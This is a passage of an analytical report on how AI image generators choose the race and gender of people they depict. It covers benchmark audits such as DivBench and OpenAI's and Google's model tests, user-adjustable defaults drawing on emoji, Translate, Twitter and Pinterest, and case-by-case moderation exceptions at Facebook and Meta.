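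In the gender results, somebody probably copied one row of scores over another. With the "diverse" wording, DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion have the same four scores to two decimal places (81.12, 71.68, 62.70 and 21.33), and two different models would almost never agree that closely.

The slip affects the paper's headline finding that diversity instructions increased the divergence from real diversity by 181.66% on average. That number is the mean of four increases for DALL·E 3, which are 50% and 63% for race and 309% and 305% for gender. The gender increases are so large because the starting figure was only 5.22%, and the 309% comes from the doubtful row. The race figures don't depend on the slip, and their average increase is 57%.

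DoFaiR can't test whether a lookup step keeps variety where it is appropriate, because every case concerns a real historical group. A system that removed all diversity from its pictures of doctors would score just as well. Wan and colleagues write that their method preserves diversity, but the version with Wikipedia facts reduced racial diversity divergence to about 15%, below the 19% that DALL·E 3 had with no instruction. That reduction is an improvement for a historical group, but the same behavior could bring back the old skew when the prompt is "a doctor".

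### Testing open and settled requests together

Friedrich and colleagues built DivBench, a benchmark that covers both kinds of request. It has 20 open prompts, such as "farmer" and "CEO", 20 with a fixed gender, such as "pope", and 20 with a fixed race, such as "samurai". They generated 100 pictures for each prompt and used a vision-language model to classify the people by gender and by four racial groups.

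They score each system on precision and recall. Precision falls when the system draws groups that don't belong, and recall falls when it leaves out groups that do. The key for "pope" lists only men, so a system that draws both men and women scores 1/2 on precision for gender. The key for "farmer" includes men and women, so a system that draws only men scores 1/2 on recall. Low precision indicates that the system failed to apply a limit set by the context. Low recall can indicate that it applied a limit that doesn't exist, though an uncorrected model will have low recall too.

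Nearly all the commercial and open models had high precision and poor recall. The exception was Adobe's Firefly, which varied people the most, including people it should have left alone. It had the highest recall and the best combined score, but lower precision than the others. That ranking depends on counting both errors equally, and a company that has just had to apologize for its pictures of soldiers may consider varying people wrongly worse than failing to vary them.

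Friedrich and colleagues then applied three corrections to Stable Diffusion 3.5. The first pushed pictures toward a randomly chosen gender and race, whatever the prompt. The other two asked a language model, Llama 3, several times to complete a sentence about the gender and descent of the person in the prompt, and took the majority answer. One used that answer to steer the image model directly, and the other wrote it into the prompt.

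Random steering made the pictures more varied but changed people it should have left alone. Rewriting the prompt with Llama's answer gave the highest precision and recall of all the systems compared, including Firefly. This is the best evidence that one system can vary who appears as a doctor and still depict the pope correctly. But the comparison used only 60 prompts, most of them a word or two long. Real requests add settings, dates and several people, so the language model has more chances to misread them.

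The answer key also assigns a race to the prompt "olympic medal winner", which is questionable because people of every race have won Olympic medals. Friedrich and colleagues acknowledge that their categories are one choice among many.

*Where Fact Ends and Fairness Begins* (2025) treats the same problem as a formal trade-off. It tests models with objective questions, derived from 19 real-world statistics, and with subjective questions that call for treating groups evenly. It then proves that a model can't score perfectly on both factuality and fairness. For example, if 80% of the workers in a job are men, a set of pictures can't both match that share and show men and women equally. Pictures that match the workforce have an entropy, a measure of variety, of 0.72, compared with 1 for an even split.

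The proof limits what a system can do with a single request. A system can still give accurate results for one request and varied results for another, and a default that depends on context requires only that.

Even when the language model interprets the context correctly, the image model may respond badly to the rewritten prompt. *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (2025) tested diversity prompts for five occupations on several image models. The prompts made the people in images from Stable Diffusion XL Turbo and Google's Imagen 4 much more varied, but barely changed DALL·E 3's output. With Grok-2 Image, they often shifted the demographics so far that the pictures became uniform again. A company would therefore have to retest its instructions whenever it changed the image model.

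### OpenAI's tests of GPT-4o

In March 2025, OpenAI replaced DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT with an image generator built into GPT-4o, so that the model could use what it had learned from text when generating images. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) compares the two generators on open prompts such as "a doctor" and on prompts with an expected answer, such as "The founding fathers".

| Measure | DALL·E 3 | GPT-4o image generation |
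|---|---|---|
| White, pictures of individuals | 90% | 67% |
| Black, pictures of individuals | 0% | 19% |
| East Asian, pictures of individuals | 7% | 2% |
| Male, pictures of individuals | 86% | 79% |
| Open prompts for individuals that gave more than one race in 20 tries | 52% | 85% |
| Open prompts for individuals that gave more than one gender in 20 tries | 35% | 46% |
| Expected attributes matched on history-type prompts | 92% | 97% |

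OpenAI's newer image model produced more variety than the older one and also made fewer errors on the Founding Fathers (3%, down from 8%), so more variety doesn't always reduce accuracy. This result fits the idea that a model that interprets requests better can treat different requests differently. It doesn't prove it, because OpenAI changed the whole image model at once and didn't test the parts separately.

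The newer model wasn't more varied in every respect. The share of East Asian people fell from 7% to 2% in pictures of individuals and from 13% to 4% in pictures of groups. Gender also remained very uneven from one prompt to the next. Only 46% of the prompts for individuals gave more than one gender in 20 tries. OpenAI also reports an entropy of 0.27 for gender, which is what a split of about 95 to 5 would give. A single 79–21 split would have an entropy of 0.74, so OpenAI has apparently averaged over prompts. Many requests for a single person must still have produced almost all men or almost all women.

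OpenAI ran this test on its own product and left out much of what an outsider would need to check it. It gives two examples of the history-type prompts but not the full list, the number of prompts or a margin of error. It chose only cases in which the people should all share the same attributes. The 97% is therefore weak evidence of how the system handles a group like the Vikings, where the right answer is a proportion. OpenAI also included prompts of a different kind in this score, such as "A stereotypical Indian person".

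The comparison also depends on which version of DALL·E 3 OpenAI used. According to a footnote, the model worked through a "tool call", in which a language model decides whether to request a picture and writes the prompt for it. Some test prompts never led to a picture. OpenAI doesn't give the language model's instructions. By March 2025, ChatGPT's diversity rule had been gone for more than a year, so the 90% probably describes DALL·E 3 without it. A 2024 audit, *A Unified Framework and Dataset for Assessing Societal Bias in Vision-Language Models*, had found only 49% of the people in DALL·E 3's pictures to be white. The two numbers aren't directly comparable because the prompts and classifiers differ. Still, OpenAI's test doesn't show that GPT-4o drew more varied people than DALL·E 3 had under the fixed correction.

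OpenAI wrote that it wanted the model to fill in missing details "in ways that reflect relevant context" and that it planned to add more diverse examples to later training. Its eventual goal was to adapt open requests to the user's location. A request for "a doctor" could then have one target distribution in Lagos and another in Oslo. But using location this way could also assume a context the user didn't intend, since a user in Oslo may be illustrating a story about Lagos.

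### Google's figures for Imagen 3

Google measured a similar but smaller shift between Imagen 2, the model behind Gemini's pictures in February 2024, and Imagen 3, which replaced it that August. For general requests for people, the share of faces with the lightest skin tones fell from 69.2% to 63.6%, and the share of people who looked masculine fell from 67.3% to 62.5%. The share with fairly dark skin doubled, from 8.1% to 16.7%, but the darkest tones still accounted for only 1.6%.

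The larger change was among images generated from the same prompt. Half of the prompts produced people of only one apparent gender with Imagen 2, compared with 15.5% with Imagen 3. A separate Google team generated 100 pictures for each of 140 professions and found a change in the same direction. The share of people with the lightest skin tones fell from 71% to 59%, and the share of women rose from 30% to 36%. Of the people who looked feminine, 86% looked younger than 35, compared with 60% of those who looked masculine.

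For historical groups, Google gave no score and reported only that the model behaved as users would expect. It also ran these tests on the image model alone, not on Gemini as a whole. In the tests, Imagen 2 drew mostly light-skinned people, although Gemini had used it in February 2024 to draw Black and Asian German soldiers. The tuning that led to those images must have changed the output a great deal, and a test of the image model alone would have missed it.

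### What the companies report in 2026

OpenAI's later documents don't repeat the demographic tests. The card for ChatGPT Images 2.0, from April 2026, reports how well OpenAI blocks pictures that violate its policies. The card for Images 2.5 does the same by category, including sexual content, hate, violence and extremism. For example, 0.36% of hostile prompts about hate produced an unsafe picture with the main 2.5 model. Neither card gives the mix of people in pictures of "a doctor" or reports whether the models draw historical groups, such as the Founding Fathers, correctly.

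One result in the Images 2.0 card does bear on the reasoning step. When testers tried to get forbidden pictures, 22.0% of the pictures made in the ordinary mode broke the rules before filtering, compared with 6.7% in thinking mode, which can reason about a request and search the web. OpenAI says it trained the thinking model to turn harmful requests into safe ones. A reasoning step can evidently change what a picture shows, which would help a model that looks up the German army of 1943 before drawing it. It could also override a user who asked for something unusual but harmless.

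Google advertises historical accuracy without publishing a test of it. Google DeepMind claims in its *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025) and *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026) that the models can use real-world knowledge to produce "historically accurate scenes". Both cards also list world knowledge and factuality among the models' remaining weaknesses, and neither has demographic figures. Google DeepMind's index, *Model cards*, lists a card for a newer image model, Nano Banana 2.1, dated October 6, 2026.

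The model card for Gemini 3.1 Flash Image has one comparison of the model with and without a lookup step. The model scored 1,114 for the factual accuracy of its infographics with reasoning and web search, and 1,074 without them. On the usual Elo scale, a 40-point gap means the version with search would win about 56% of direct comparisons. The difference in overall preference for the two versions' pictures was within the margin of error. So looking things up helped a little where the picture had to convey facts, but the card doesn't show whether it helped with pictures of people.

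Google also leaves part of the decision to the customer. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google launches Nano Banana 2 with speed, image quality improvements* (2026), when Google released Gemini 3.1 Flash Image as Nano Banana 2, it recommended the new model for speed and the older Pro model for work that needs "maximum factual accuracy". A teacher who picks the fast model for a history lesson may not realize that the choice affects accuracy.

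### What outside audits find

Since the companies publish so little, the best recent evidence comes from outsiders, and it mostly shows too little variety. In Balestri's January 2026 audit, for instance, Google's and OpenAI's models drew almost only faces that a classifier labeled white. But Balestri tested both models through their developer interfaces, and ChatGPT and the Gemini app may handle the same request differently because they can add their own instructions.

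*Exposing Blindspots* (2025) found that newer open models still drew mostly male doctors and athletes, mostly female nurses and fashion models, and people with light skin in most occupations. It used only 10 pictures per occupation from each model, which is enough to detect a strong skew but not to measure its size. Small samples can also make over-correction look more complete than it is. In one set of 15 Gemini pictures of a doctor performing surgery, every surgeon was a woman, but a model that drew women 82% of the time would produce such a set about once in 20 tries.

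Few audits test both open and settled requests together, as DivBench does. *BiasIG* (2026) comes close. It tests eight image models and three debiasing methods, measuring both the lack of variety in images from open requests and the failure to follow explicit instructions about people. It also tries to separate a model's ignorance from discrimination, which is useful here because retrieved facts should help mainly with ignorance.

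### When the context is a photograph

When a user uploads a portrait and asks for a change of clothes or setting, the photograph already shows what the person looks like, so a correct system should keep their race and skin tone without being told to. In *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing*, Seo, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested whether three open-weight editors do this. They used 84 portraits, one for every combination of seven races, two genders and six age groups. They gave each editor 20 instructions per portrait, such as showing the person as a chief executive, a cleaner or a wheelchair user, and produced 5,040 edited pictures in total. None of the instructions asked the editor to change race, gender or skin tone.

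Two AI models rated the results, and by their scores the editors lightened the person's skin in 62% to 71% of the pictures. The rate was 72% to 75% for Indian and Black people, 54% for East Asian people and 44% for white people. The raters flagged a change of race in 14% of the edits of Indian people but only 1% of the edits of white people. In these edits, the system fails to use clearly visible context and reverts to its usual skew.

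The AI raters probably exaggerated the lightening. Seo and colleagues also paid 30 people to rate a sample of the pictures on the same five-point scale, where 3 means no change in skin tone and higher scores mean lighter skin. On the same 500 pictures, the three editors averaged between 3.46 and 3.64 from the AI raters and between 3.18 and 3.22 from the people. The people therefore saw about a third as much lightening, but they confirmed that it differed by race.

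The researchers then tried a remedy that resembles fact-augmented prompting. An AI model described the person's visible features, including skin tone, hair and nose shape, and the system placed this description before the user's instruction. On FLUX.2-dev, the editor that had changed people's race the most, the average race-change score fell by 1.48 points for Black people and 1.23 for Indian people on the five-point scale. It fell by 0.06 for white people because there was little to correct. Because the description named features rather than racial categories, the editor had less opportunity to introduce stereotypes associated with those categories.

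## Defaults that users can change

The prompt "a doctor" has no single correct depiction, even for a system that interprets context perfectly. A children's author and a hospital in Seoul may want different people. A company can leave the choice to users by showing them the default and letting them change it.

### Four degrees of control

| Degree of control | What the user does | Image generators in 2026 |
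|---|---|---|
| Naming the attribute | Writes "a Korean doctor in her sixties" | Standard, though models don't always comply |
| Standing personal setting | States a preference once, for all later requests | Only indirectly, through the general instructions that users can save in chatbots such as ChatGPT |
| Visible choice among results | Picks from several pictures | Available where a tool returns several pictures, as Midjourney has long done, but they may all show similar people |
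| Control over the mix | Sets proportions, such as half women | Found in research systems; no major product is known to offer it |

Naming an attribute in the prompt works only if the system follows the prompt, and Firefly didn't when a reporter asked for an old white man. Users also have to think of the attribute before they see the picture, or notice afterward that something is missing. Google relied on users to name attributes when it brought back pictures of people in 2024.

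### Fair Diffusion

Control over the mix has existed in research since early 2023, when Friedrich, Brack and colleagues (2023), in *Fair Diffusion*, gave users of Stable Diffusion a way to set the proportions without editing their prompts or retraining the model. Felix Friedrich later led the work on the DivBench benchmark. The method has three steps:

1. A lookup table, which any user can fill in, lists subjects that produce skewed pictures and an instruction for each. The program checks whether the prompt contains one of them, such as "firefighter".
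2. The program draws a direction at random, with odds the user has set. At even odds, it steers half the pictures toward "female person" and away from "male person", and the other half the opposite way.
3. It applies that push at every step as the model turns noise into a picture.

The third step builds on how diffusion models normally follow a prompt. Let n(z) be the model's estimate of the noise in the unfinished picture z, and n(z, p) its estimate when it also has the prompt p. The model exaggerates the difference between the two by a factor s, and Fair Diffusion adds a term γ for the chosen direction. In simplified form:

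noise to remove = n(z) + s × [n(z, p) − n(z)] + γ

Friedrich and colleagues tested this on 150 occupations. Without the extra term, Stable Diffusion 1.5 exaggerated the gender skew of its training pictures in 56% of the occupations, roughly matched it in 22% and reduced it in 22%. With the term applied at even odds, the median share of women came within 4 percentage points of 50%, both for occupations that had leaned male and for those that had leaned female. The rest of each picture changed little. A few occupations still missed the target. One was "dishwasher", because most training pictures with that label show the machine.

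The large test used an automatic classifier and covered only two genders. Instructions to depict nonbinary people gave unreliable results. For skin tone and ethnicity, the paper includes sample pictures of firefighters but no comparable count.

Users can also choose other odds, such as 70 to 30 to match a country's workforce. The odds apply to each picture separately, so a small batch can still look uniform. Four pictures will all show the same gender 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 12.5% of the time at even odds, and about 25% of the time at 70 to 30. The lookup table still ignores context, so an entry for "firefighter" would presumably also apply to a London fire crew of 1890.

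### Emoji and the yellow default

Other products have offered similar controls to far more people. In 2015 Unicode, the consortium that standardizes text characters, added five skin-tone modifiers for emoji of people. An emoji without a modifier is supposed to have a "generic, non-realistic skin tone", such as the yellow of a smiley face. On a phone, a long press on the emoji can bring up the other tones.

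In *Self-Representation on Twitter Using Emoji Skin Color Modifiers*, Robertson, Magdy and Goldwater (2018) found that 42% of the 13 million emoji that could take a skin tone had one in a sample of tweets from 2017. They also examined the tweet histories of 4,099 users with a usable profile photograph. About a quarter of these users never changed the default yellow, and about the same proportion always did. Users with the second-darkest of five skin tones added a modifier in 82% of their tweets with such emoji, compared with 52% for the lightest-skinned users.

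The study found that most people picked a skin tone close to their own. It found little sign that people used the tones to mock others, as some commentators had feared. Light-skinned users chose a dark tone, and dark-skinned users a light one, in well under 1% of their tweets, and positive messages outnumbered negative ones.

The default yellow emoji was less neutral than Unicode intended. *Black or White but Never Neutral* (Robertson, Magdy and Goldwater, 2021) describes a study in which 488 Black and white Londoners read short posts and judged who had written them. Both groups tended to read the yellow emoji as a sign that the author was white, and white readers did so more strongly. That may help explain why darker-skinned users changed the default more often. If so, the people it fits worst do most of the correcting.

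An image generator can't copy even this imperfect solution, because a realistic doctor needs a human skin tone, whereas a cartoon hand can be yellow. People may also change an image generator's default less often than they change an emoji's. An emoji usually represents its sender, who has a personal reason to get it right, while "a doctor" on a slide represents somebody else.

### Two translations side by side

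Google Translate used to guess a person's gender, as image generators do. Turkish has a single pronoun for "he" and "she", and the program translated the Turkish for "he/she is a doctor" as "he is a doctor" but used "she" for a nurse. In December 2018, Google began to show both the "he" and "she" translations.

*Providing Gender-Specific Translations in Google Translate* (Johnson, 2018) describes the first system. A classifier decided whether a Turkish query left the gender open, which Google estimated was true of about 10% of them. The translation model then produced a feminine and a masculine version. If the two differed in anything besides gender, a final check made the system show the single default translation instead. This check was so strict that the system offered both versions for only about 60% of the queries that needed them.

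In April 2020, Google reversed the order of the steps. *A Scalable Approach to Reducing Gender Bias in Google Translate* (Johnson, 2020) explains that the new system translates first, checks whether the translation added a gender that wasn't in the original, and if so rewrites the sentence with the other one. The reduction in the share of translations that made an unrequested choice of gender rose from 60% to 95% for Turkish, and was at least 90% for Finnish, Hungarian and Persian. When the system offered two versions, it was right to do so 97% of the time.

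The other 3% probably did little harm, because when the program wrongly offers "she" beside "he", the correct translation is usually still on the screen. A hidden correction gives the user no alternative. Someone who asked Gemini for a German soldier received only the altered pictures. However, Google's figures cover only what the program displayed, not which version people chose or whether they noticed they had a choice.

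The approach works well for pronouns because two versions cover most cases. Seo and colleagues needed 84 portraits to cover every combination of race, gender and age in their editing test. A generator could show a varied handful, but somebody would have to choose which ones. Even with just two translations, Google had to decide which to show first. It lists them alphabetically by gender label, so in English the feminine comes first.

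### Twitter stops choosing the crop

In 2018, Twitter began using an algorithm to crop photos in timelines. The algorithm scored each region of a photo by how likely people were to look at it, and centered the crop on the highest-scoring region. In September 2020, users posted examples in which it had kept a white face and cut out a Black one.

In *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come*, Twitter said its analyses so far hadn't shown racial or gender bias, but promised people more control over their pictures. It had run 200 trials for each pair of groups. That gives a margin of error of about 7 percentage points either way, which is too wide to detect a small bias reliably.

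Three of the company's researchers, Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra (2021), in *Image Cropping on Twitter*, then ran 10,000 trials per pair, which cut the margin to 1 point. In each trial they joined photographs of two celebrities and recorded which one the algorithm favored. If it treated groups equally, each would win half the time. Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021) summarizes the departures from 50%:

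| Comparison | Favored group | Points above 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | Women | 8 |
| White and Black people | White people | 4 |
| White and Black women | White women | 7 |
| White and Black men | White men | 2 |

Users had also complained that the algorithm cropped to women's bodies. In a sample of 100 pictures of each gender, about three in each group were cropped away from the head, usually because of something like the number on a sports jersey.

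Part of the unfairness came from the cropping algorithm always choosing the highest score. If two faces score 0.51 and 0.49, it picks the first every time, however often people share the picture. Yee and colleagues considered choosing at random in proportion to the scores. This would have reduced the effect, but made the crops unpredictable and still given the person posting no say.

They concluded that even equal rates would not be enough. Cropping one of two people out of a photograph means something different if the caption calls them software engineers than if it calls them criminals, and the algorithm can't detect that difference. So they compared options that gave users more control, including choosing among several suggested focal points, setting their own, and not cropping the picture. The first two require more effort from users, many of whom don't care how their pictures are cropped.

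Twitter chose the option that required the least from users. In May 2021, it began showing standard-shaped photographs in full on its phone apps, with an accurate preview before posting. The company reported positive feedback but gave no figures. Twitter could stop deciding how to crop these photographs because users had already settled the framing when they took or chose them. An image generator can't do the same with a request for "a doctor", because there is no original picture to show.

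### Pinterest's filter and its automatic mix

Pinterest, where people search for and save pictures, uses both a user control and an automatic correction. According to Social Media Today, nearly 60% of its top 100 skin-related search terms in one year already included a tone, such as "olive skin". In 2018 Pinterest began testing a palette that let people narrow beauty searches to a range of skin tones, and its *Introducing More Inclusive Beauty Searches* announced the wider launch.

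In Quartz's *Pinterest introduces filter by skin tone to make its search more inclusive*, a company representative gives two reasons for not guessing each user's skin tone and silently adjusting the results. Classifying people by race might be illegal, and it would fail users such as hairdressers, who have clients of every skin tone. The second reason applies equally to image generators, because an illustrator's own appearance is a poor guide to whom they need to draw.

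The filter does nothing for people who never touch it, so Pinterest also varies some results automatically. Silva, Juneja and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Online Matters*, describe a system that first checks the category of a request. It varies skin tones for fashion and beauty but not for home decor, which makes it a context-conditioned default. The main measure of success is

Div@k = searches whose top k results include every skin-tone group ÷ all searches

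This target is looser than the ones discussed for doctors. With four groups, a page of ten pictures meets it whether the split is 7, 1, 1 and 1 or close to even, so Pinterest can pursue it without settling on exact proportions. But it only makes sense for a page of results, because a generator that returns one portrait at a time would always score zero.

Silva and colleagues report that their methods significantly improved diversity in live use, while measures of how useful people found the results stayed level or rose. They suggest that a future system could let users control how much the results vary.

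### Who changes a default

Supporters of user control argue that it respects what people want and spares a company from finding one answer for everybody. On the second point, a user quoted in *Personalizing Content Moderation on Social Media* (Jhaver, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) said that without personal settings, a mostly white team "in some corner of the world" decides what an Indian boy sees.

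Respecting what people want is a strong argument for letting them change defaults when they know what they want and can express it. The 24 social media users in these interviews often had trouble with both. They tried word filters, switches and sliders that hid offensive posts in a simulated feed. Several couldn't tell what "toxicity" covered, or how one level of a slider differed from the next. One said it was hard to specify in advance what would bother him. They understood the settings better when they could see example posts change. A slider labeled "diversity" would probably confuse people similarly unless it came with sample pictures.

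The work of adjusting settings put some participants off. One said that after a day's work he would think, "Nope I don't want to click so much." Another used social media to relax at lunch and didn't want to spend that time "designing or customizing or engineering". But many of the others were willing to adjust settings. Jhaver and colleagues also cite a survey of 983 American adults in which 52.4% preferred a personal setting to a platform-wide rule for handling hate speech.

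These products only partly support the common claim that hardly anyone changes a default. The interviews give reasons why people might not bother, but they don't measure how many people leave the default alone. The survey records what people say they prefer, which may differ from what they do. When Social Media Today asked a Pinterest executive how many people used the skin-tone filter, he said the number had grown fivefold in a year, which could mean a rise from 0.1% of users to 0.5% or from 10% to 50%. The only actual rate is for emoji, where most of the sampled users changed the default at least sometimes.

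None of these studies covers image generators. The best guess is that people will often change a default when the control takes one tap and the picture represents them, and rarely when they have to open a settings menu to change how a stranger looks.

How a control is presented also matters. In 2021 Intel drew an outcry when it showed Bleep, a tool for filtering voice chat in games, with sliders that let players choose how much misogyny or racism they wanted to hear. Jhaver and colleagues note that Twitch, a streaming site, had similar sliders that caused no such reaction, perhaps because their labels described how much the tool would filter out. A generator that asked users what percentage of their doctors should be Black might meet the same hostility as Bleep, even if it worked exactly like a control with less blunt wording.

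### The starting value

However good the control is, the system needs a setting for users who don't touch it. Suppose users make their own choice in a share c of requests for doctors. The share of women across all the pictures is then

c × (share of women where users choose) + (1 − c) × (share of women in the default)

If the default gives 20% women, and users choose an even split in a tenth of requests, the overall share of women is 0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 20% = 23%. The company's choice of default still determines most of what people see. This is true even if the company leaves the model uncorrected, since an uncorrected model also produces a particular mix.

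The generator could refuse to draw people until the user has chosen their demographic traits. That would remove the default, but users would have to answer a question before every picture, and the company would still have to decide which options to list. Unicode had to make that decision for its emoji skin-tone modifiers, which are based on a dermatologists' scale of six skin types. It merged the two lightest types and kept the other four separate.

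Technical methods also leave the question open. *Fair Diffusion* explicitly declines to argue for any specific proportion. *FairGen* (2025) can hold a diffusion model to any target distribution, but treats the question of which distribution is fair as outside its scope. User control makes a bad default easier to escape, but the arguments about equal shares, population shares and actual shares apply to the default just as they did to a fixed correction.

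### OpenAI's turn toward user freedom

When OpenAI added GPT-4o's image generator to ChatGPT in March 2025, it also loosened its rules. Joanne Jang, who led the company's work on model behavior, wrote in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (Jang, 2025) that OpenAI was moving from blanket refusals on sensitive subjects toward preventing "real-world harm". Jang also wrote that AI lab employees "should not be the arbiters" of what people may create, and that staff regularly failed to foresee good uses of their own products.

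One of Jang's examples directly concerns race. Earlier versions had refused requests such as "make this person's eyes look more Asian" or "make this person heavier". Jang argued that the refusals wrongly implied these features were offensive in themselves. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the aim similarly. Windows Central's *I love ChatGPT 4o's unhinged image generation capabilities* quotes him as saying that the tool should avoid offensive pictures unless the user wants them, and then make them "within reason".

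The Decoder's *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT* suggests that more than a new philosophy was behind the change. Elon Musk's xAI was placing almost no limits on its image generator, and American politics had turned against content moderation. These pressures were real, but they don't make Jang's argument wrong.

The policy gives users more freedom to name attributes, which is the first degree of control. It doesn't offer a setting for the demographic mix, and ChatGPT still has to choose a person's attributes when the user names none, as OpenAI's tests of GPT-4o that month showed.

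Critics object that some of the harm falls on people outside the conversation, and a user can't accept it on their behalf. Editing the eyes in an uploaded photograph could be a harmless experiment with one's own portrait or a way to mock a classmate. A University of Technology Sydney commentary (UTS, 2025) warned that a more powerful and less censored tool would worsen fears about deepfakes, realistic fake pictures of real people.

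OpenAI handled public figures with an opt-out list, which lets anyone its models can depict ask not to appear. Depiction is therefore the default, and the person depicted has to act to change it. UTS observed that politicians seemed either to have decided against opting out or not to know that they could. A private person is even less likely to know. According to Jang's post, people under 18 get stricter protections without having to ask.

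Personal moderation settings aren't comparable here because they change only the user's own feed, while a generated picture can reach many other people. Some of the people Jhaver and colleagues interviewed said they didn't consider hiding a post censorship because it affected only their own feed. Even so, they all wanted platforms to remove the worst material, such as calls to violence, for everyone. Friedrich and colleagues acknowledge a related risk, that the control their method uses to even out a skewed demographic mix can also make it more skewed.

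The objection is weaker for invented people. A user who wants a white doctor for one slide does very little harm, and the broader harm of stereotyped pictures comes mostly from what millions of people get without asking. That is a reason to choose the default carefully and let users change it. But for pictures of real people and material meant to degrade a group, the company has to set limits that users can't switch off.

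Those limits also need exceptions. Jang writes that OpenAI decided not to ban swastikas completely because they also appear in educational and cultural settings, and that the company was working on better ways to detect harmful uses. A user setting would not help detect those uses, because a history teacher and a harasser would both turn it on.

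## Exceptions to moderation rules, granted case by case

Social networks needed exceptions for swastikas years before image generators did. A rulebook for Facebook's outside reviewers, leaked in 2012, prohibited any picture of a swastika unless the caption or another part of the post suggested that the user wasn't promoting it. *The New Governors* (Klonick, 2018) uses that rulebook and interviews with former employees to trace how Facebook and YouTube came to write such rules, and what they did when a rule gave a bad result.

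### From standards to rules

When Dave Willner, who later led trust and safety at OpenAI, joined Facebook's moderation team in 2009, the team's guidance was about a page long. It listed things to delete, such as "Hitler and naked people", without explaining why. Charlotte Willner, who had started a year earlier, recalled that most of her training amounted to "Feel bad? Take it down."

Lawyers call an instruction like that a standard. It states a purpose and leaves the judgment to whoever applies it, as "don't drive too fast" does. A speed limit of 65 miles an hour, by contrast, is a rule. Any two police officers will apply it the same way, but it forbids a safe 70 on an empty road and permits a reckless 60 on ice.

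Standards worked while the reviewers were few and alike. In 2006, ten people at YouTube checked for violations using a one-page list. Then uploads multiplied, users spread around the world, and both companies came to rely on reviewers from many backgrounds. Dave Willner told Klonick that even forty college students would disagree about what to delete if told only to remove racist speech. He wrote about 15,000 words of rules based on things a reviewer could see. "You cannot tell people to delete photos with ugly clothes in them," he said. The instruction has to refer to something visible, such as orange hats. To judge a threat, reviewers looked for four details (time, place, method and target) and removed the threat if it contained three.

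While training reviewers in India around 2010, Facebook gave them a list of visible signs that a picture was too sexual, followed by a general standard, which was to remove anything else that felt sexual. Within a day or two, the reviewers were taking down pictures of open-mouthed kissing.

*Content or Context Moderation?*, Caplan's study based on interviews with ten platforms, describes a trade-off between context and consistency. At smaller companies such as Vimeo and Patreon, policy and enforcement tend to happen in the same place, so employees can consider a post in context. Reddit and Wikimedia rely on volunteers, who set norms for their own communities. Facebook and Google separate the staff who write the rules from the far larger number who enforce them. According to Caplan, companies of that size want consistent rules, partly so users can understand them and partly so employees can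 carry them out.

However, the rules leave out facts that matter in some cases. Willner noticed this with art, saying "There are no art pixels" for a reviewer to find. Art came up only as a possible exception to a rule about nudity, racism or violence, and whether a picture qualified depended on facts outside it, such as who made it and why somebody had posted it. Reviewers often disagree with one another about those facts. An earlier version of the leaked rulebook barred reviewers from making these judgments about graphic images and allowed no exceptions for news.

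Facebook's quality check was poorly suited to catching the resulting errors. The company often gave the same post to several reviewers, and a supervisor looked again if they disagreed. This helps catch careless reviewers, but when the rule itself is wrong for a post, careful reviewers all make the same mistake, so there is no disagreement to prompt a second look.

Keydar, Mor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Bending the Rules* that Facebook's written hate speech policy became more rule-like over the years, while the language models that help enforce it behave more like standards. They call the result "rules by the millions", meaning a vast number of tiny distinctions that no person wrote or can oversee. Such a model might leave up a post that a strict reading of the policy would remove, but the user couldn't identify the exception that allowed it.

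### The photograph from Vietnam

In September 2016, the Norwegian author Tom Egeland posted a famous news photograph on Facebook. It shows a nine-year-old girl, burned and naked, running from a napalm attack during the Vietnam War. Facebook removed it, probably because of the nudity, and suspended Egeland's account. It removed the photograph again when Espen Egil Hansen, editor of the newspaper Aftenposten, reported on the takedown, and when Norway's prime minister, Erna Solberg, posted it. Hansen responded with an open letter to Mark Zuckerberg on the paper's front page. Hours later, Sheryl Sandberg, Facebook's chief operating officer, said the company had made a mistake and would rewrite its rules to allow the photograph.

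The reviewers had applied the rule correctly, since the picture does show a naked child. The reason to keep it is its historical importance, which the rule didn't mention.

Klonick gives Facebook little credit for responding so fast. The company had probably removed the same photograph thousands of times, and to her knowledge had never restored it, because the earlier users weren't famous authors, newspaper editors or heads of government. When Klonick wrote, ordinary users could appeal the loss of a profile or a page but not the removal of a single post.

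In October 2016, Facebook's policy staff announced that they would begin to allow more posts that people found newsworthy, even if the posts broke the rules. The company was under pressure over the photograph, and its employees were also arguing about posts by Donald Trump, then a presidential candidate, which Facebook had left up although they violated its hate speech policy. An exception for newsworthy posts could cover both the historic photograph and posts by a speaker as powerful as Trump.

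### Meta's newsworthiness allowance

Meta, Facebook's parent company, still uses that exception. According to Meta's *Our approach to newsworthy content*, anybody's post can qualify, and the company does not presume that a politician's words are newsworthy. Reviewers at Meta start the process by passing a post up to the content policy team. Meta does not describe any way for users to request an exception.

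The policy team weighs the public interest in the post against the risk of harm. It asks whether the post reveals an imminent threat to health or safety, or expresses a view in a current political debate. It also considers the country, including whether an election or a war is under way and whether the press is free. A serious enough risk of physical, emotional or financial harm outweighs any public interest.

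Two of Meta's decisions show how it weighs public interest against harm. During protests in Colombia, news outlets shared a video of alleged police brutality with a slur audible in the background. Meta kept it up because the public interest outweighed the harm of hearing the slur. A harder case was a video of uniformed men beating and mocking prisoners. The caption suggested that the prisoners were captives of Azerbaijani soldiers. Meta normally removes posts that identify prisoners of war, since exposure can endanger them. It allowed this one because it found no sign that captors were using such videos to mistreat prisoners further, and because the footage could help hold people accountable for serious crimes.

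Meta shows a warning screen before disturbing material and can limit the post to adults. It also publishes an annual count of the exceptions it grants. The last column of the table compares each count with Meta's removals, using a rough figure of 277 million posts a year. That figure comes from Imran Ahmed of the Center for Countering Digital Hate, as reported in The Star's *YouTube loosens rules guiding the moderation of videos* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times article.

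| Year to June 1 | Allowances | For politicians | Covering more than one post | Removals per allowance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 68 | 13 (19%) | Not given | 4.1 million |
| 2023 | 69 | 9 (13%) | 17 | 4.0 million |
| 2024 | 32 | 14 (44%) | 6 | 8.7 million |
| 2025 | 44 | 20 (45%) | 6 | 6.3 million |

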